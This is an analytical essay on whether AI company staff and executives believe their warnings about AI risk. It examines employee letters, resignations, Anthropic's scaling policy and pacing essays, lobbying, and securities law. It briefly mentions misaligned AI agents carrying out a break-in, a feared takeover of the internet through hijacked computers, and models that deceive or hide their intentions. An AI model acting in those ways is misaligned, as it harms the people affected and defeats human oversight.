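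The signers were a small part of their companies' workforces. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division. The staff numbers presumably include recruiters and salespeople, so the share among researchers was probably higher. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, or may have been nervous, busy or unaware of it.

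Nearly a quarter of the signers supported even this mild text only on condition that their names be hidden from the public. That is a fairly direct sign that speaking openly still carried risks, though some may have feared abuse from strangers more than trouble at work. The anonymous comments on the letter's website don't sound more alarmed than the signed ones, which suggests that anonymity didn't release much stronger fears, but there are only five of them. One Anthropic employee is terrified that society isn't prepared, while a Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the models' hacking abilities.

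The letter was also less independent of the companies than an employee petition usually is. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to a paraphrase in Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. An employer that helps word a petition makes it much safer for staff to sign, but also gains some say over what they leave out. Without earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the letter milder.

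Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling". He suspected that readers were meant to associate the phrase "address emerging risks" with the recent break-ins, while signers could take it to mean the risk of machines replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a letter that mentioned stopping would have lost many signatures. Hendrycks made the same trade-off in 2023 when he kept the extinction statement to one sentence.

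### What the signers wanted

Signers disagree about what the letter was for. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in September, said that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this "was the intent" of the letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, had a different impression. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying "they don't want a pause."

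Seventy signers left public comments, which support both men. The four quoted here went well beyond the text they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague David Clyde feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now.

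Other signers barely went as far as the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing AI "could do more harm than good" and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to put more of their effort into safety without slowing research at all. The letter therefore understates what some signers wanted and slightly overstates what others wanted, as one would expect of a text that more than a thousand people had to accept.

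None of the 70 comments contains the word "extinction", although some come close. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it. Coxon, Marks and Evan Hubinger all signed the letter without commenting. Six weeks later, all three wrote that AI might kill everyone. They probably believed it in July too, so this is an unusually well-documented case of people signing a statement much milder than their beliefs. But nothing in the letter contradicts what they believed, and they could reasonably have thought that a mild letter would achieve more than an alarming one because more people would sign it.

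### Letting others know where you stand

Some signers hoped the letter would change what people in the industry believed about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once researchers in America and China could see that all the others also wanted to slow down.

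Employees of Google and OpenAI had made a similar argument in February 2026, in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The American military wanted AI companies to loosen their limits on how it could use their models. When Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* cites reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take on the work. Nearly a thousand of their employees asked the two companies to refuse the military's demands. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

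The February signers were describing a problem of second-order beliefs. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each refuse the Pentagon's terms if it expected the other to refuse. If each wrongly expects the other to give in, both will accept terms that neither wants. Both would refuse if they knew each other's actual position.

Slowing AI development may be harder. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing while its rivals slow down. If that is right, a company that learns its rivals are worried has no new reason to slow, and may even see an opportunity. The July signers seem to have understood this, because they asked for tools to pace the whole industry instead of just announcing their concern.

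The February letter is also better evidence of courage, because its signers opposed contracts that their own employers might want, while those who signed in July did so alongside their chief scientists.

### What it used to cost to speak

Two years earlier, in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to disparage it, or risk losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth a lot of money. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

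The next month, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, lists the four things they wanted from employers:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- a way to report concerns anonymously
- freedom to raise them with regulators and the public
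- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The 2024 letter had 13 signers, and the four who then worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all put their names to a message that the company had helped to write. Speaking publicly had evidently become less risky, at least for messages of that kind. It is less clear that the risk had fallen for accusations against the company, such as those in the 2024 letter.

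Agreements of this kind make silence hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and never criticised it might have been content, or might have signed such an agreement. Ordinary confidentiality duties make the accounts of people who do speak harder to verify, because a former employee can more easily describe the mood in the office than publish the messages that would prove it. This may be why Coxon offered no documents.

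### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Coxon had spent three years working on the early stages of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Calcalist). He also urged other researchers not to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

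Coxon's charges were narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

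Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, which makes a crude financial motive unlikely. This evidence is weaker because he kept his equity in OpenAI and could still profit if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company. But he had accused OpenAI of recklessness too, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote its shares.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Marks said that concern rose with seniority, and that the plan, to the extent there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

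Hubinger's remark about having no plan is even better evidence of what he believes than his figure, because no company would want its head of alignment to say that in public. Marks's claim about seniority is harder to assess. Amodei's later remark that he mostly agreed with Coxon fits it, and so does the number of chief scientists on the July letter. But thezvi thought the organisers had focused on getting prominent signers, which would produce the same pattern even if junior staff were just as worried.

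Earlier resignations attracted much smaller audiences. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

| Who resigned | Main complaint | Recorded views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
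| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours; more than 14 million later that month |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | More than 150 million in about 48 hours |

The later figure for Sharma comes from Rubacek's *The World Is In Peril* (2026), and the one for Coxon comes from Forlini (2026). The counts are comparable only for the first two days, when Coxon had about 150 times as many views as Sharma. View counts don't measure how many different people viewed something or whether they agreed with it.

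Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference and calls Leike's post "nearly identical". But the posts he quotes are less similar than that. Leike's best-known line is about OpenAI's priorities. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just" from AI but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo notes that he explained this with a footnote citing a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". Coxon made a claim anyone could understand, and senior colleagues confirmed it the next day.

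The public was also more willing to listen. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, and polls found that more than 70% of Americans did not want one nearby. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground (Interconnects). The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had since made people more receptive.

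### Was it a cascade?

In the threshold model, Coxon's post would have revealed fears colleagues already had and made them safer to voice. The evidence for this is fairly good. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, many AI researchers had anonymously given estimates like Hubinger's. Hubinger and Marks had signed only the mild letter in July, and they spoke plainly as soon as Coxon had.

The July letter fits the model less well. If many employees had been waiting for others to sign first, the publication of more than a thousand signatures should have brought in many more. The count rose from 1,134 to 1,224 by the next day and eventually to 1,324, the figure Willison gives. That is an increase of only 17%. The organisers may have already reached most of the willing signers in private, where the first names could have encouraged others to sign. If not, something other than the number of colleagues who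 had signed kept the remaining employees from signing.

Some employees had also changed their minds recently. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic commented on the letter that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". His colleague Alex Cloud recalled that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave instructions to an AI model, which ran the experiments. Walker Smith, an engineer at Meta, called the Hugging Face break-in a clear warning sign. When new evidence frightens everyone at once, the result looks much like a cascade to outsiders, even if no one had been hiding their views.

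People can also endorse a shared view without forming their own belief. Suppose 100 people each have a private hint about whether a danger is real, and each hint has a two-in-three chance of being right. They announce their opinions one at a time. If the first two both say that the danger is real, the third should agree even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one, and so should everyone after her. All 100 will then agree because of the first two hints. If the danger is not real, there is a one-in-nine chance that both of those hints are wrong.

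Economists call this an information cascade. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a looser version, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one and can make agreement look wider than it is. In Granovetter's model, each new speaker reveals a real belief, while later speakers in an information cascade add no new information. Granovetter's model fits Hubinger and Marks reasonably well, since they work on the problem and gave reasons, but many of the people who shared Coxon's post could easily have been part of an information cascade.

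Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a "substantial group" of employees at frontier companies share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He also calls the launch opportunistic media coordination. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups for help with publicity. This would help explain the size of the audience, but not what Coxon or his colleagues believe. Lambert considers such preparation normal and thinks nobody foresaw how widely the post would spread.

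His stronger objection is that the insiders are sincere but wrong. He thinks staff at the leading companies, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement, and that they underestimate how much human bottlenecks will slow recursive self-improvement. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport similarly attributes the companies' conduct to a "technological salvation ideology". He also accuses the Anthropic researchers of having no interest in stopping, which is unfair to Marks, whose thread mentions staff who desperately want to slow down.

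If Lambert and Newport are right about the atmosphere, the pressure inside Anthropic might run the other way. In a company whose chief executive signs warnings, employees who are less worried about AI risk may keep quiet, and some people may have signed the July letter to fit in. Anthropic's higher share of signers is consistent with this pressure, with a more tolerant employer, or with worried people choosing to work there. An anonymous survey that also asked staff what they think their colleagues believe could help separate these explanations.

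Some people also still suspect that the warnings were marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale. But Axios had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". If they had been exaggerating for investors, they would probably have sounded calmer in private. Conversations with reporters aren't entirely private, and a source might want to impress reporters too. Still, a company seems unlikely to advertise itself through an employee who resigned in protest and a head of alignment who said the company had no plan.

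## Company promises to stop or slow down

Hubinger was able to say publicly that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he doesn't decide what Anthropic trains. The executives who do decide have published promises about when they would stop or slow down. Such a promise is better evidence of belief than a signature on a letter, because the company might have to give up a product to keep it. So far, the largest companies have tended to make the promises that would require them to give up the most conditional on what their rivals do.

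### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also joined. More companies signed over the next nine months.

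The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, setting out which levels of severe risk they considered unacceptable and how they would keep their models below those levels. If they could not reduce a model's risks enough, they would "not develop or deploy" it, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also reports. Taken literally, this last promise goes further than anything governments promised at Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi. Because it covers development, a company would break it by building such a model even if it kept the model for its own use.

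But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, and there is no penalty for getting this wrong. The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why.

The promise mostly committed the leading companies to what they were already doing. Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit and said it would stop developing a model if it could not bring a "critical" risk under control.

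Some of the frameworks have an exception that the Seoul text does not. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A company that used such an exception could keep building a model that its original framework would have required it to stop building.

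### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that the company had to put in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key sentence, which required Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

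Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for the most capable systems. One threshold is AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. The safeguards would have to restrain even the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security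 research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and a report reviewed by an outsider. It expects to lead the industry but says it can't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

An appendix to the new policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay development. In one, it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, so the policy doesn't promise a delay in the situation that most worries Anthropic's staff. Amodei describes such a race when he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

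Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

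Some outsiders regarded the rewrite as a broken promise. One participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in the first place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some people now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who reprinted the July employee letter.)

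Anthropic could more easily have kept the promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass. It says it considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's purpose. The new text probably describes more accurately what its executives would do under pressure, so weakening the official statement brought it closer to their private belief. But the change also shows that the 2023 promise was less binding than it looked, because the company could rewrite it before keeping it required a major sacrifice, and the penalty was criticism that a company can survive.

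In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. By November it had paused without being required to.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

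He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about safety from them. Today's models show researchers what can go wrong, so extra time would be more useful. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
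- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic bound itself only to the first step, and did so without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators had begun work there by the end of November. The promise is useful because outsiders could check whether Anthropic keeps its other promises, but an evaluator's report of a danger does not by itself stop a training run.

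On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Pacing would block the training or use of models beyond certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

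Anthropic also took several steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety had not improved enough by January. More than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

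Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI might develop, estimates that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much Anthropic's waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

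| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | — |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (60-day wait) |

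The training delay has little effect because Anthropic's research continues during it. Staff can keep improving their methods, and the run that starts in January can presumably use what they have learned since November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each generation of models. But researchers can still work with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the model's 37 days.

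These figures are rough. Both sets come from the same model, so their agreement does not confirm it, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies maintain the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, a compulsory 60-day wait would provide only about four months, while Amodei wants an extra year or two. His law could get closer to that target if regulators lengthened the wait or blocked training runs, but nothing Anthropic has done alone comes near it. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

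A delay can do little for the world and still hurt the company a lot. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when rivals are so close. Six weeks of security work may also be useful even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. If so, the delay is a sacrifice that signals concern, though it is a weak safety measure.

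Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm, though one day's price is weak evidence, especially so soon after a share sale, and they may have been reacting to something else. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The evaluators now working inside the company should be able to tell whether the delay is real.

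ABC News also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A few weeks earlier, METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The scaling policy's threshold is a different measure, with the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, but the finding suggests that Anthropic may be close to the kind of system whose safety it says it cannot guarantee alone.

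### Why a worried company might keep racing

Coxon and Häggström think that people who believe Amodei's warnings should stop building the technology. The companies answer that stopping alone would achieve little. The July employee letter made the same point when it cited pressure on every company not to slow down unilaterally.

Suppose there are only two AI companies, A and B, and both believe the following made-up chances of catastrophe.

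| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 20% | 18% |
| **A stops** | 18% | 5% |

The risk falls by 15 percentage points if both companies stop, but by only 2 if A stops alone, because B is still building the same technology. A's leaders could therefore call the race terrifying, ask the government to stop both companies, and keep building in the meantime without contradicting themselves.

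But A needs some further reason to keep racing, because these numbers don't quite justify it. Someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would stop even if no one else did, since an 18% risk is still better than 20%.

One possible reason is influence. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance of an agreement to stop if it leaves the race, and a 30% chance if it stays at the frontier, where politicians listen to it and rivals copy its safety practices. If it leaves, the risk is (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 18%) = 16.7%. If it stays, the risk is (0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 15.5%. Racing is the safer choice, but only because A expects to have so much influence. If the chance of an agreement with A still in the race were below 22%, A should leave.

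Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a real-world version of this argument. He says Anthropic tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this kind of influence. But when Anthropic reviewed its policy in February, it admitted that discussions about safety had made little progress with the federal government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a leading company pulls its rivals faster towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still influence others from second place.

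If A were much more careful than B, A's stopping alone could even raise the risk. Coxon says Anthropic's staff justify racing this way. Whether the justification holds depends largely on whether a company is right to think it is more careful than its rivals, and every company has a motive to think so.

Money is the least flattering reason, and it also changes what would end the race. Suppose falling behind is as bad for A as 3 extra points of risk, and pulling ahead is as good as 3 fewer. A will race while B races, because stopping alone now feels like a 21% risk instead of 18%. But A will stop once B has, since 5% is better than the 15% that racing on would feel like. Two such companies need only a reliable way to know that the other has stopped. If pulling ahead were worth more than 13 points to A, it would race even after B had stopped. That is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described,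 and only a rule with penalties could restrain A.

Racing is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a company is insincere. All of these companies race while their rivals do, and a company that thought the danger was nonsense would race too.

### What a company can do alone

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now also develops frontier models, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down.

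Sacks has a point. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Amodei and Hassabis suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. OpenAI had also paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reports. Both companies remained at the frontier. A company can evidently delay training for a while without falling behind, although it may not be able to stop for a year or two.

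But Sacks's answer is incomplete. In the example with two companies, telling each that it is free to stop does nothing about the 13 points of risk that disappear only if both stop. Governments limit fishing for much the same reason, even though every boat owner is free to stay in harbour.

A company that believes AI is dangerous can still take many safety measures without falling far behind its competitors. It can give outside evaluators access, publish reports of incidents, move staff to safety work and secure its models against theft. Anthropic has done more of this than its policy required. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of some decisions but not others, and that in some cases Anthropic had less choice than it seemed.

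People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about how much a company should do. Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so they would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei thinks that careful work could make the risks "very small". If he believes that, six weeks in one case and 14 days in another are a reasonable start. The difference between what Anthropic does and what its critics would do may therefore reflect sincere disagreement about how hard alignment is.

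### Lobbying for binding rules

A company's lobbying is a better test of what it believes than whether it races, because a binding rule would hold back its rivals too. A company that believes the numbers in the table should want such a rule even if it also wants to win, because a 5% risk with everyone stopped is better than a 20% risk with everyone racing. A company that thinks the danger is nonsense doesn't have that reason to want one.

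By this test, most of the industry did badly for several years. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Senate Bill 1047 in California, and OpenAI also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. Neither measure was designed to slow AI down, so a company could have wanted a slowdown and still thought them badly written. But both covered the companies' rivals too, so competition is a weak excuse for resisting them.

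In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend Senate Bill 1047 so that the state could not act against a developer before a catastrophe had happened. After they amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

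In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for AI to be regulated like aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal would let the government block models that presented unacceptable risks. He said Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too soon might have missed them.

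That argument is reasonable, but in 2023 Anthropic thought it knew enough about future dangers to write rules, in its first scaling policy, about when it would pause. Amodei could reply that a company can correct its own policy quickly, while a bad law may last for decades. Anthropic later rewrote its policy, which supports him but also shows why a promise that a company can rewrite cannot replace a law.

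The most awkward evidence against Anthropic is a draft bill it had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October, five weeks after the first pacing essay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. It would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws.

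In June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators, and to be able to block a model for presenting "unacceptable risks", which are much easier to show than an imminent catastrophe. An official who waited until a catastrophe was imminent might act too late, particularly if the danger came from an AI system that had learned to hide its intentions. So the company was asking for less in private than its chief executive was in public, as critics who suspect exaggeration would expect.

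A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic may have thought a weak federal law was the strongest one that could win enough votes, since the Republicans who then controlled Congress mostly wanted light regulation. This explains the court requirement better than it explains the override of state laws, because Congress could have passed weak federal rules and left stronger state ones alone. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

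By 30 November Amodei was asking for more again. In his second essay, he says government agencies should test models themselves or license the organisations that do. Agencies should also be able to block both internal training and public releases through an administrative process. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and says obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Either the leaked draft had never reflected what he wanted, or the criticism had changed his position. Democrats had also gained ground in the November elections, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. This made a stronger bill more realistic and opposing one riskier.

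Support for limits is also less convincing when it comes from the leading company. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A rule that held every company to the same pace would help preserve Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's support for such rules will be stronger evidence that the concern is genuine if it continues after a rival takes the lead.

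## Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because nobody else could hold it to that promise. It had less freedom with the document it filed on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. American law lets buyers of shares sue a company over what it tells them or leaves out at the time of the sale. The State of AI pointed out in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. Now Anthropic's officers and directors had to sign a description of that risk, and they could lose money if it misled anyone.

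### What a company must tell the buyers of its shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Most of the statement is the prospectus, the document buyers receive. SEC rules require a section on material risk factors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Supreme Court has told judges to decide whether an event that may never happen is material by weighing how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

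The SEC reviews prospectuses but does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Buyers do much of the enforcing themselves. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if a registration statement contains a false material fact, omits one that the law requires, or omits one without which the rest is misleading. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains that they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the statement. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Buyers can also sue its directors and the banks that sell the shares, but these defendants can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable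 care.

Most statements about the future of AI are opinions, which are harder to call false than statements of fact. The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes and had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company.

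According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Court ruled that an opinion does not count as an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. In such a case, investors don't have to prove that the company disbelieved its own words, according to Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements of opinion*.

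Unlike a minister who signs a summit declaration without believing it, a company can face an expensive lawsuit if its registration statement gives an opinion the company doesn't hold.

### Why the law produces long lists without probabilities

Suppose a company's lawyers see a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that would cost shareholders $10 billion. Leaving it out of the prospectus exposes the company to an expected loss of up to $10 million in lawsuits, while adding a paragraph costs almost nothing. If the event never happens, nobody can sue over the warning. Warnings also help protect a company's optimistic forecasts. Choate's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Liability Under Section 11* describes the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which companies have long relied on when their statements about the future turn out wrong. A company therefore has nearly as much reason to list a danger it thinks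 is far-fetched as one it fears.

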